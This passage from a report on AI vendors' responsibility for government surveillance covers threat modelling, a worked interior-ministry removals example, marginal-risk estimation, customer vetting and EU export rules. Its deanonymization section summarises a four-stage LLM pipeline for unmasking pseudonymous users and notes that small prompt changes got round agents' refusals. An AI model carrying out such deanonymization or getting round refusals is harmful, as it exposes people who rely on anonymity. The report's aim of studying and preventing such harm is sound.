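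The analyst still has to decide which data flows are acceptable, and can easily accept one just because the system's owner intended it. In a worked example, NIST considered the step at which a person's sample goes to a technician known to work on a particular disease. It found one relevant threat, linking, because the choice of technician could connect the sample to the disease. It dismissed disclosure because the only disclosure was "inherent in the workflow and therefore unproblematic". That is reasonable in this example, because the person had given informed consent. But a ministry designs its own workflow, and could make sharing files with the removals department a routine step. An analyst who followed the same reasoning would then dismiss that disclosure too.

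It is also sometimes unclear whose privacy is at stake. MDN's *Privacy threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, covers risks to the people who use an application. The users of a ministry's software are officials, while the people described in its files do not use it. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has a better starting point for government customers. It holds that both breaches and the mere existence of authorised processing can put people's rights at risk.

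### Human rights impact assessment

A human rights impact assessment begins with the people a product may affect and works back to the company. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard for corporate conduct in this area, companies should identify harm that they cause, contribute to or are linked to through their products. How much a company must do about a harm depends on its involvement, but a harm several steps away from the product still belongs in the assessment. *Phase 3* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020), guidance written for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, gives an example that a security review would probably miss. A sensor maker sells to a car company, which starts a car-sharing service and records every journey in full. The government demands the records and uses them to find people who attended an opposition meeting.

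Assessors rank harms by severity, which has three components. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* defines *scale* as the gravity of the harm, *scope* as the number of people it affects or could affect, and *irremediability* as how hard it would be to restore those people to their earlier position. A harm can be severe on any one of the three.

Kernell and Veiberg suggest grading each component from A, the most serious, to C:

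| Component | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Over 20% of the people in the area, or over half of an identifiable group | Over 10% of the people in the area, or 10–50% of the group | Over 5% of the people in the area, or under 10% of the group |
| Scale | Possible death, or lasting damage to health or quality of life | Loss of basic necessities such as education or livelihood, or of something the group values highly | All other harm |
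| Irremediability | Difficult or impossible to put right | Possible but not easy | Easy |

The alternative measure of scope, the share of an identifiable group affected, matters a great deal here. Kernell and Veiberg imagine a harm that reaches only 0.1% of a platform's users but a quarter of a religious minority, and they consider the second figure more relevant. They also grade a sentencing algorithm whose risk scores defendants cannot appeal. It affects few people in absolute terms, but they are mostly indigenous, so scope gets a B. Scale gets an A because of the damage to the right to a fair trial. Irremediability gets a B because a court can change a sentence but cannot give back the years lost. Kernell and Veiberg consider the overall severity high, but stress that there is no universal threshold and that the grades depend on judgement.

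Likelihood is considered only afterwards, to help decide which of several severe harms to address first. In AI 800-1, by contrast, risk combines probability and magnitude from the start, so a disaster that seems improbable can rank below a frequent nuisance. There is a good argument for putting severity first when the concern is repurposing by governments. The probability that a ministry will turn its casework software against the people in its files may depend on the next election, which a software vendor has no special skill at forecasting. The drawback is that nearly every sale to a police force or border agency could lead to some severe harm, so the vendor can't use severity alone to decide which sales to worry about most.

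Kernell and Veiberg also warn against offsetting harms with benefits. If a vendor finds that its service gets refugees faster decisions, the assessor should record that benefit separately and not subtract it from the harm. They also say severity grades should come from dialogue with the people affected or, if that is impossible, with organisations that can represent them. This is the hardest requirement for a vendor to meet before a confidential government sale.

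### A worked example: the interior ministry

Suppose a vendor sells a translation and document-search service to the interior ministry of a country of 8 million people. The service runs on another company's general-purpose model. Caseworkers upload applicants' letters, interview statements and medical reports, and the service translates them and answers questions such as "Does the applicant mention relatives in this country?" The contract is for casework, and the ministry uploads 60,000 files in the first year.

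The country is home to 52,000 people who fled one region of a neighbouring state, and 38,000 of them appear in the files. Eighteen months after the sale, parliament ends their temporary right to stay. The ministry connects the service to the national identity and address registers and gives its removals department access. An official then asks the service for every household with a member from that region. The registers alone can't identify these households because they record nationality but not region. But applicants named their home villages in the case files, in several scripts and dozens of spellings. The service has turned these names into one searchable form, so it returns 9,500 households.

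The main harm is forced displacement, even though parliament authorised it. It falls first on the 38,000 people in the files, but also on relatives who are citizens, people from other regions whom the system wrongly places in the group, and the 14,000 group members without files, who may now avoid any office that could open one.

The 38,000 are less than 0.5% of the country's population but 73% of the group, so scope gets an A. Losing a home and a livelihood would get a B for scale, or an A if people face violence where they are sent. The ministry could cancel a removal order before carrying it out, but a family already across the border may have no home to return to and no safe way back, so irremediability also gets an A.

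This step identifies the relevant actors. The caseworkers and the removals department belong to the same customer and may share an account. The contractor that connects the registers matters because it will probably ask the vendor for technical help. A later government might widen the search to another group. The neighbouring state's security service is a serious outside threat because it could learn from the files who fled and what they said about it.

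The completed table shows the rest of the threat model, including the stages and the product's part in them. The assumptions are worded as the vendor might have written them at the time of sale.

| Stage | What happens | The service's part | Assumption at the sale | Warning sign | Point of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Applicants hand over documents to get a decision | Stores what caseworkers upload | The files are from open cases | Bulk uploads of old files | Delete files when a case closes |
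| Translating | Village names and family ties become searchable in one language | Does all of it | Officials read translations to decide the case in front of them | Searches rise while new cases do not | Limit each search to one assigned case |
| Linking | The ministry matches people in the files to identities and addresses | Supplies names in a standard form and answers queries across the registers | The service has no link to other databases | A request to connect a register; new users from the removals department | Review every new connection before enabling it |
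| Ranking | Officials sort households by district and size | May sort them, though a spreadsheet would do | No answer covers more than one case | Exports with hundreds of names | Block bulk exports |
| Acting | Officers deliver the orders and remove families | None | A caseworker and, on appeal, a court consider each person individually | A bill in parliament; complaints from lawyers | Courts can halt removals; the vendor can suspend the service |

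Suspending the service is less effective than it looks, because by the time officers knock on doors, the ministry has its list and no longer needs the software. The vendor's useful interventions are all in the earlier rows of the table, and several are design decisions it has to make before delivery.

An attack tree shows which of those interventions would work. The goal at the top, "a list of households to remove", requires three things joined by AND: knowing who belongs to the group, knowing where people live, and matching the two. The ministry already has the addresses. The matching branch has an OR beneath it, because the ministry could use connected registers or export the translated names and match them in its own database. The vendor's refusal to connect the registers therefore works only together with a block on bulk exports.

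The membership branch is a better place to cut. If the vendor blocked searches across many files, officials would have to read them one by one. At 20 minutes each, 60,000 files would take 20,000 hours, or more than ten years' work for one person. Fifty people could finish in about three months, so the limit would delay the list and make it more expensive without preventing it. The value of that delay is a question of marginal risk. The ministry may be able to download the files from its own archive and run an open-weight model on them, in which case the vendor's limit would protect nobody.

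The methods would have raised the alarm at different times:

| Method | At the sale, for casework alone | After the ministry connects the registers |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 threat profile | Only if the list of actors includes the ministry | At the linking stage, if someone rewrites the chain of tasks |
| Misuse case | When the designer writes down the hostile version of "search a file" | Already raised |
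| Attack tree | Only if someone proposes "list households" as a goal | Where the branches for membership, address and matching meet |
| LINDDUN | A mild alarm, because search can link relatives' files and applicants may not know | A strong alarm at the new flow between the files and the registers |
| Human rights impact assessment | At the first step, when the assessor considers who is in the files and what the state could do to them | The same severity, now with a high likelihood |

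The human rights assessment does well on timing, but an engineer would not have learned from it that limiting searches to one case matters more than refusing the connection. The attack tree shows this, but only if someone has already thought of the goal to put at the top. It makes sense to use the human rights method to identify the harm and the actors, and the technical methods to identify the stages and the interventions. A small vendor that can do only one exercise would do better to spend an afternoon writing misuse cases with a refugee lawyer than to complete a long security checklist.

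### How threat models fail

A threat model of the ministry's service that lists only outsiders can deal thoroughly with stolen passwords, the foreign security service and the careless contractor. Even if the vendor fixes every weakness found, the removals would still go ahead. Better security protects the people in the files from the state they fled, but it does not stop the state they live in from using the service against them.

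Rating each function separately is a subtler mistake. A reviewer could reasonably give translation and document search low ratings, and the vendor would not rate address matching because the registers belong to the ministry. Each rating would be defensible, but the list of households depends on all three functions together. Kernell and Veiberg call the combined effect of several products or activities on the same people "cumulative impacts", and observe that developers, customers and regulators all tend to assess products singly. One of their examples is facial recognition combined with speech and sentiment analysis. An assessor can avoid the mistake by rating the whole chain as if it were a single product before rating any part of it. Exchanging information between companies also helps, since the model's developer, the vendor and the contractor each know a different part of the chain. The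 U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers share threat profiles with others in the supply chain, except where the details are too sensitive.

Some threat models cover only the AI's output, so the assessment ends once a test shows that the service's translation is accurate. DHS's reasoning about ELITE was partly similar, since it rested on the fact that the AI's output was only an address. Errors become more serious when the assessor follows the output to the person who acts on it. If 2% of the ministry's matches are wrong, officers will visit 190 households that should never have been on the list. Accuracy also stops being reassuring, because a list with no errors would displace the intended 38,000 people more efficiently, and an assessor who treats accuracy as the safeguard has accepted the list's purpose without discussing it.

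Assessments that leave out the affected communities tend to miss facts that diagrams don't show. In the example, people from the region might have told the vendor that several families often register at one address, or that a village name can reveal someone's religion. Consultation is hard when relations are bad or the contract is secret, and assessors should then be open about the limits of their work. Teaching Business and Human Rights Forum's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* describes an assessment of the Marlin Mine, commissioned by the board of its owner, Goldcorp. Disputes with the local community limited the assessors' contact with the people affected, so they could only call the result a "human rights assessment", not an impact assessment. A software vendor that has spoken to nobody outside the ministry should claim no more than that for its own assessment.

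Consultation has limits too. Kernell and Veiberg note that people may not know that a product affects their rights, for example when a platform promises anonymity but its anonymisation is flawed. They want assessors to take people's perceptions into account without treating them as decisive. Refugees grateful for quick translations might well have supported the sale.

The most predictable failure is that nobody revisits the threat model. The vendor's assumptions were all true on the day of the sale and all false eighteen months later. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to add threat profiles as research reveals new risks and to revise their estimates when wider conditions change, but it does not name the events that matter for a government customer. For the ministry, those would be a new law about the people in the files, a new department among the users, a request to connect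 another database, and a sharp rise in searches. The vendor can see the last three in its business records and learn about the first from the news.

Kernell and Veiberg's guidance includes an exercise from the consultancy BSR, called futures thinking, that can help a vendor prepare for such events before they happen. The assessor picks a plausible development, traces its first-, second- and third-order effects, compares them with a list of human rights, and works out what the company could do. For example, if parliament ends a group's right to stay, the first effect is that the removals department needs names and addresses. The second is that it asks for access to the case files, and the third is that people stop telling caseworkers, and perhaps doctors, where they come from. The vendor could have worked this out before the sale, which would have given it a reason to limit searches from the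 beginning and to make a named employee responsible for reopening the threat model when the bill reached parliament.

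## Estimating how much the AI adds to the harm

In the ministry example, how much the vendor's limit on searches would protect people depends on what the ministry could do without the service. This comparison gives the product's *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what the same actor could do with the tools already available. Estimating marginal risk helps a developer decide where safeguards are worthwhile. It can also become an excuse for omitting them, because almost any product seems to add little harm compared with what a well-equipped secret police force can already do.

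### Choosing the baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step method for models with downloadable weights. The assessor identifies the threat and the actor, describes the risk, and then the defences, that would exist without the model, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily the defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the seven was about surveillance.

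The description of the risk without the model is the baseline, and it depends heavily on who the actor is.

| Actor | What it can do already | What a general-purpose model is likely to add |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled intelligence agency | Employ linguists, write its own software, search its own archives | Coverage of material that nobody had time to read |
| Poorly resourced police force | Follow a few suspects, search by keyword, wait for a translator | Whole functions that it lacked, including custom software |
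| Private individual | Spend evenings on a search engine | Something close to an investigator's technique, for a few dollars a target |

The cases from Mali and Syria suggest that the second row can matter a lot. A large agency would have had its own engineers and Arabic speakers, so Claude's help would have added less.

Cybersecurity risk modellers already separate actors in this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses separate scenarios for attackers of different capability, from phishing gangs to state espionage, and estimates the risk without AI for each. Its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), derives those estimates from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. Surveillance agencies rarely publish how many people they search or how often they are wrong, so anyone assessing the risk of repurposing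 will usually have to rely on case studies and experts.

It is also unclear whether "the tools already available" should include other AI models. If they do, each developer can argue that its product adds little to what its competitors sell. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies could then all behave recklessly, partly because each expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly objects to using existing models as the only baseline, because total risk can grow quickly while each release looks acceptable. If each new model raises the total risk by 5%, the risk doubles in about 15 releases.

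It seems best to report both how much harm AI adds compared with tools that don't use it, and how much harm a refusal to sell would prevent, given that the buyer could use the best alternative model instead. The second figure can be close to zero even when the first is large.

Both should be absolute numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, suppose a model lets an agency that monitors a million people monitor 5% more, while a small police force goes from monitoring 20 people to 200. The police force monitors ten times as many people as before, but that is only 180 more people, compared with 50,000 more for the agency.

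### How cheap work can add harm when no output is new

A post about a night shift, a complaint about a bus route and a photograph from a school fair may together identify a particular nurse, even though each reveals little alone. A patient investigator could always have made the connection, but the nurse was protected because nobody would spend a day identifying her.

Five US Supreme Court justices wrote that tracking a man's movements by GPS for 28 days breached his reasonable expectation of privacy, but they gave no clear rule for other cases. Bankston and Soltani, in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, therefore compared the costs of different tracking methods, because high costs protect people from being tracked. The Dish's *Digital Stakeouts Are Dirt Cheap* (2014) quotes their estimates of $250 an hour to follow one target covertly on foot and $275 by car. At the lower rate,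 28 days of continuous pursuit would cost $168,000, so the police could do it to very few people. Soltani (2014), in *The Cost of Surveillance*, presents the rule he and Bankston proposed, which is that people lose a protection they could reasonably rely on once the cost of tracking falls tenfold.

The rule was written for courts, but it also helps explain what a test of single outputs misses. An agency that can afford to investigate 100 people will presumably choose the 100 it suspects most. If each investigation costs a hundredth as much, the same budget covers 10,000 people. The agency had not considered the additional 9,900 worth the money, so the added surveillance falls mainly on people it has less reason to suspect.

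Kapoor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about sexual images of people who have not consented, where they judge the marginal risk to be considerable. Photoshop users could make such images long before generative AI, but a model adapted to one person's likeness lets someone with no skill do it. The researchers judge the marginal risk to be low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already have good tools and defenders can use the new ones too. Surveillance lacks that defensive benefit, because people can't protect themselves in a comparable way with a tool that reads their messages.

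### Large-scale deanonymization

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of AI's contribution to a surveillance task. The researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, tested whether large language models (LLMs) could identify the person behind a pseudonymous account. Computer scientists had long known that a few facts can be enough to identify someone. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex single out 87% of the US population. But the older attacks needed structured data, such as tables of film ratings, and most of what people reveal online is in ordinary prose.

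The researchers needed accounts whose owners they could verify without exposing anyone who was hiding. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, and used a model to remove names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from their profiles. Then they gave each profile to an AI agent with web search and asked it to identify the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, a *recall* (the share of all targets it found) of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so its *precision* (the share of its answers that were right) was 90%.

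It did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It found 13 of 25 academics at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice at 90% precision. The researchers also tested the agent on real anonymised transcripts from Anthropic's published interviews with 125 scientists. They ran it on the 33 who discussed their past research, and judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. They had to check those matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

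Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process, which is roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification for the Hacker News group. The researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours, which is plausible, but they did not time any investigators.

To test larger numbers, they built a pipeline of four stages:

- Extract: a model turns a user's posts into a summary of identifying details, such as profession, town and hobbies.
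- Search: software converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the candidates with the most similar ones.
- Reason: a model compares the shortlisted candidates with the target and picks the likeliest.
- Calibrate: a model rates its confidence in each match, so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

They compared this with adapted versions of a well-known 2008 attack, in which Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. In each test, every target had a true match among the candidates.

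| Test | Targets | Candidates | LLM recall at 90% precision | LLM recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in a general film forum to the same user's posts in specialist ones | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's older comments to newer ones, at least a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

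In the first test, much of the recall came from the reasoning stage. With search alone, recall at 99% precision was 4.4%. In the film test, recall rose with the amount people disclosed. At 90% precision, it was 3.1% for users who mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who mentioned ten or more. Larger candidate pools gave people only moderate protection. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and the researchers extrapolate that it would be about 45% with a million.

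Two features of the design probably make the results look stronger than they would be in practice. People who link their accounts to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, and the researchers accept that recall may be lower for people who are. The older method was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for ratings, and the researchers had to give it attributes taken from prose. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) compared the two approaches on the original Netflix data, which suits the older method, and found a much smaller gap. With the least information about each target, GPT-5 identified 79% and the older method 56% to 60%. The language model's main advantage is evidently that it can use ordinary text, such as the messages an agency intercepts.

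A follow-up, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), allows a rough comparison between hosted and downloadable (open-weight) models. It gave agents 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people and asked them to name the people. The five best set-ups succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases, and two of the five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. A developer that stopped its hosted model from doing this task would therefore have prevented little, at least against someone able to run either of those two. With web search switched off, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

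### Why refusals give limited protection

Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking this kind of misuse. Their pipeline summarises text, computes embeddings and ranks candidates, and each of these requests looks like ordinary use. A model that refuses to "find out who this is" may still summarise the person's posts and compare two summaries. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a plainer account for general readers, Lermen adds that some agents refused during the tests, but small changes to the prompt got round the refusals. Neither refusals nor monitoring would stop someone who used an open-weight model.

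Wen and Li also found that when they instructed the models to protect privacy, accuracy on a sample of transcripts fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it while searching, so anyone who could read the search log could have found it there.

Lermen thinks the best short-term defence is to restrict access to data, for example by limiting bulk downloads and detecting automated scraping. This could hinder a stalker or a foreign contractor, but not a ministry that already holds the files or an agency that intercepts messages itself.

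### What it costs to read a million messages

Suppose an agency intercepts a million text messages a day. An analyst who spends about 14 seconds on each message can read 2,000 a day, so the agency needs 500 analysts on duty. If each analyst costs $100 a day, which will be too low for some countries and too high for others, the agency pays $50,000 a day.

Now suppose a model reads the messages and each is 200 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), for a total of 200 million tokens a day. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, so reading everything would cost $20 a day. Adding a ten-token label to each message ("protest", "family", "nothing") would cost another $5 at the output price of $0.50 per million, bringing the total to $25 a day, or about $9,000 a year.

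The result depends on the date, but not on one company's prices. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, noted in November that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember cost the same for prompts of this length. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of the previous Luna model by about 80% in July, to $0.20 per million input tokens. The reading would have cost about $200 a day before that cut and $40 after it.

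Several things could make the real cost higher:

- A model that reasons before it answers produces more output. At 500 extra tokens per message, the bill rises by $250 a day.
- Speech costs more than text. OpenAI's cheapest listed transcription rate is $0.003 a minute, so a million one-minute calls would cost $3,000 a day.
- An agency that does not want a foreign company to handle its intercepts has to buy hardware and run an open-weight model. The published price is then only a rough guide.

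None of these brings the cost near that of the analysts. Human review is a more serious complication. If the model flags 1% of the messages and an analyst spends five minutes on each, reviewing the 10,000 daily flags takes 833 hours, or the work of about 104 analysts. The agency has still cut its staff by four-fifths while covering the same traffic. It can save the rest only by reviewing less, which an agency trying to cut costs might do.

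Using AI to analyse video on a mass scale is still expensive. In *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a model examining one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million American security cameras. At 1,000 tokens a frame and $0.10 per million tokens, this would cost about $30 billion a year. He expects a given level of capability to become ten times cheaper each year, which would cut the annual cost to $300 million after two years. Because this is a forecast, an assessor should recalculate with actual prices.

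### Why most of the people flagged may be innocent

A low price doesn't show that the labels are right. Suppose a tool scans one million people to find 100 who are planning an attack. It detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

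Only 90 of the 10,089 people flagged, or 0.9%, are genuine targets. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the tool as 99% accurate, since it classifies 989,991 people correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would be 99.99% accurate.

If *p* is the share of genuine targets in the population, *d* the share of them that the tool detects, and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are genuine targets is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, the result depends mainly on *f*. For even half of the flags in the example to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 of the other people.

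The same tool's flags are much more reliable when officers start with a narrower group. If they already have a list of 1,000 people that includes all 100 targets, the tool flags 90 of the targets and 9 other people, so 91% of the flags are right. An assessor can therefore learn little from a vendor's accuracy figure without knowing whom the customer will scan.

A less accurate tool can do more harm than a more accurate one because it wrongly flags more people. If *f* rises from 1% to 3%, another 20,000 innocent people are flagged, and some may be questioned, detained or worse. Tools that cost less to use also scan more people. Analysts with an error rate of 0.5% who have time to examine 5,000 people will wrongly flag 25, while a model with twice that error rate that scans a million will wrongly flag about 10,000. Developers who only check whether the model outperforms an analyst would find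 that it does not, and might conclude that it adds no risk.

An authority may not even mind the errors. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe how people censor themselves because they believe they might be under surveillance, regardless of what the system can do. They also recount a 2022 case in the Chinese province of Henan, where officials reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest, a purpose that did not require the codes to be accurate.

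### The dispute over whether it matters

Sceptics about marginal risk usually point out that the information is available elsewhere and that capable states don't need a chatbot. China, Russia and Iran all built large surveillance systems without language models. Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that AI doesn't remove the main obstacles to predicting dissent. Dissidents are rare, so false alarms overwhelm the security services, and officials lose the promised speed if they check every alert. Citizens change their slang and habits, and local officials manipulate the data to please their superiors. In Iran, cameras failed to stop women from defying the dress code, and Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival of the January 2026 protests to extreme violence, not technology.

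Their opponents think a shortage of labour has been one of the main practical limits on repression. Patel argues that much mass surveillance is already legal in the United States and that manpower was the bottleneck. David Bader, a data scientist quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), says that building profiles of millions of Americans is no longer computationally impractical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). He was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon over this point, so he had an interest in the argument, though he also stood to lose a lot of money by making it.

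The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. The arithmetic of rare events is a strong argument against a tool that tries to predict which of a million citizens will become dangerous, but a weak one against a tool that sorts people by something they have already written down. In the ministry example, 38,000 people in the files came from the region concerned. Suppose the files also describe 22,000 others, and the service has the same error rates as the tool above. It would find 34,200 of the group and wrongly include 220 people, so more than 99% of the list would be correct. Ethnic, religious and regional groups are usually larger than the number of terrorists in a population, which makes identifying people for forced displacement an easier task for AI than predicting dissent. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves accept that AI helps regimes to identify known individuals, filter predictable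 content and sort leads for human review.

They may also overstate how much the arithmetic limits an attacker, who can accept fewer matches in exchange for fewer mistakes. Lermen and colleagues report that their method could still find about 9% of the identifiable users at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match. But to keep 90% precision at those odds, the method may wrongly match only about one in a million of the accounts without a match, and the researchers tested it on 5,000 such accounts, which is too few to establish so low an error rate. Attackers can still trade matches for accuracy, though, and identifying even 9% of anonymous critics would probably let a secret police force frighten the rest.

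On balance, the claim that capable states need no help from AI is convincing for investigating a known suspect, but not for reading everyone's messages. The intelligence service that Israeli officers described as transcribing and searching a population's calls is one of the most capable in the world, yet it evidently found the commercial models worth buying. The claim hardly applies to a poorly resourced force.

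### How to measure the difference

A controlled trial could replace much of this argument. Researchers would recruit trained analysts, police officers without specialist training, and members of the public. They would randomly assign each person to use their usual tools alone, with a hosted model, or with an open-weight model. Everyone would search the same archive of invented messages for people with certain characteristics, and the researchers would know the right answers.

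Participants should get a fixed amount of time and money rather than a fixed number of targets, because the expected effect is on scale. The researchers would record the number of correct and wrong identifications, the cost of each, and how many of the wrong ones a second person caught on review. Comparing the first two groups would show what the hosted model adds, and comparing the last two would show what its developer could prevent by withholding it.

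Nobody appears to have published such a trial for surveillance. Lermen and colleagues had no human group, and Wen and Li compared models with and without web search, not people with and without models. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, measured how often ChatGPT gave substantive help, not how much harm that help added. The method is established, however. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* advises developers to run such "human-uplift studies", and Kapoor and colleagues cite two from early 2024 on biological weapons, which found that the language models of the time gave no significant advantage over the internet in obtaining the necessary information.

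A trial would still not show whether an agency would use its new capacity, or what would happen to the people it found. To learn that, researchers would need the agency's records from before and after it adopted a model, which agencies have little reason to release. These records would include the number of people searched, the staff hours per lead and the share of leads dropped on review.

A vendor can still make a useful estimate before a sale by asking the customer how many people do the work now, how many files or messages they read, and what happens to the rest. In the ministry example, the vendor would have learned that one query could replace years of reading by hand.

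## Vetting customers and setting contract limits

A vendor starts vetting a customer when it asks how many people do the job now and what happens to the files they never get to. Vetting should happen before the sale, when the vendor has the most influence because the customer still wants something from it.

### The review before a sale

The developer must first establish who the customer is. "The interior ministry" in the earlier example includes a casework office, a removals department and perhaps a police force. The contract should name the office that will use the service and treat any other office as a new customer. Resellers make this harder. The Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, and the Pentagon used Claude through partner companies' platforms. In such cases, the developer's limits apply to the final user only if the reseller passes them on.

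The reviewer then needs to know what the customer can legally compel people to hand over, who has to approve a search, and with whom the customer must share the results. The sharing requirement is easy to miss. If a statute lets the removals department demand any file the ministry holds, even a sincere promise by caseworkers to keep the files to themselves offers little protection. A local lawyer can check this, since the staff who deal with the developer's salespeople may not know.

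The customer's record includes court rulings, United Nations findings and press reports about the agency as well as the country. A clean record is weak evidence if the agency has never had a tool like this one.

A customer's stated use should be specific enough that someone could disprove it. "Public safety" is too broad to rule anything out, but "translating documents that applicants submit, to decide their own applications" rules out searching across files. The reviewer can also compare the stated use with the order. A ministry that handles 60,000 files a year but wants capacity for five million probably has another use that it hasn't mentioned.

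The reviewer next considers who else will get access, such as contractors, partner agencies and foreign governments. Finally, the reviewer lists the events that would reopen the review. These should include the outbreak of fighting and a customer's request to delete a restriction, as well as the events already listed for the ministry, such as a new law or a new database connection.

A vendor can refuse a sale or leave out a function without proof of bad intentions. The U.S. Department of State's *Draft Guidance for the Export of Hardware, Software and Technology* (2019) advises exporters to consider withdrawing if the end-user will "likely misuse" the product to violate human rights. It covers products with intended or unintended surveillance capabilities, so it fits general-purpose AI better than most export rules do.

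### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

How much a company has to do about a harm depends on its part in it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights distinguish three degrees of involvement:

| Involvement | Example from the ministry sale | What the Principles expect |
|---|---|---|
| The company *causes* the harm through its own conduct | The vendor carelessly publishes the case files | Stop, and help to put the harm right |
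| The company *contributes* to harm that others also bring about | The vendor connects the address registers and builds the household search for the removals department | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm, and help to put right its share |
| The harm is *directly linked* to its product through a business relationship, but the company did not contribute | The ministry breaks the contract, copies out the translated names and matches them in its own database | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship; no duty to provide a remedy, though it may choose to |

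*Leverage* means the ability to change what the other party does. A company with too little is expected to seek more, for instance by joining with other suppliers. Before ending the relationship, it should consider how severe the harm is and whether leaving would cause more. For example, if a vendor cuts off a ministry that uses its translation software, refugees with pending applications also lose their translations.

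Most disputes are about whether a company contributed to a harm or was only directly linked to it, because the duty to provide a remedy depends on the answer. The relevant factors are how much easier the company made the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and what it did to prevent it. The UN human rights office interprets the Principles to mean that a company that learns of continuing harm and takes no reasonable steps over time may come to be contributing to it. Ignorance that results from poor diligence is not much of a defence, because the Principles expect companies to look for harm.

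The model's developer is one step further from the ministry than the vendor, so it would usually only be linked to the harm. That would change if its engineers helped tune the household search. The Principles are not a treaty, and a displaced family could not sue under them.

### Sales in conflict areas

Under the Principles, companies in areas of armed conflict should treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance, partly because they and their staff may face liability for complicity in war crimes. UN experts call the additional review needed in these areas *heightened due diligence*. Besides the ordinary review of how the product could harm people, the company assesses how the sale would affect the conflict by examining who is fighting, what they are fighting over, and which side would gain from the product.

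Vetting should begin before fighting starts, when a government passes emergency laws or officials start describing a group as an enemy. Because the customer is a party to the conflict, the reviewer needs other sources of information and should repeat the review more often than usual. The company should also plan at the start how it would withdraw, since suddenly ending a service that an army depends on may endanger civilians.

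The Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose steeply during the war, which would have looked like a growing account to a sales team. Under heightened due diligence, the companies would have asked what the new capacity was for when war broke out, before most of the growth took place. Microsoft has since changed how it reviews contracts.

### The European procedure for unlisted surveillance products

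European export law has one of the few official procedures for this kind of review. Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821 covers *cyber-surveillance items* that are not on the EU's control list. An exporter that is aware such an item is intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, must notify its national authority, which decides whether the export needs a licence. The authority can also require a licence on its own initiative.

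The Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) set out four reviews. Suppose a Belgian company wants to sell a package called CallSearch to a security ministry outside the EU. CallSearch transcribes intercepted calls with a general-purpose model and lists everyone who mentions a chosen subject.

The first review determines whether the product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the design, though the product may have other uses. CallSearch probably qualifies, because the people on the calls don't know anyone is listening and the package has little other purpose.

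In the second review, the company asks how someone could misuse the product, either on its own or as part of a larger system. Red flags can include the company's own advertising, if it promotes covert surveillance, and reports that a customer elsewhere has misused a similar product.

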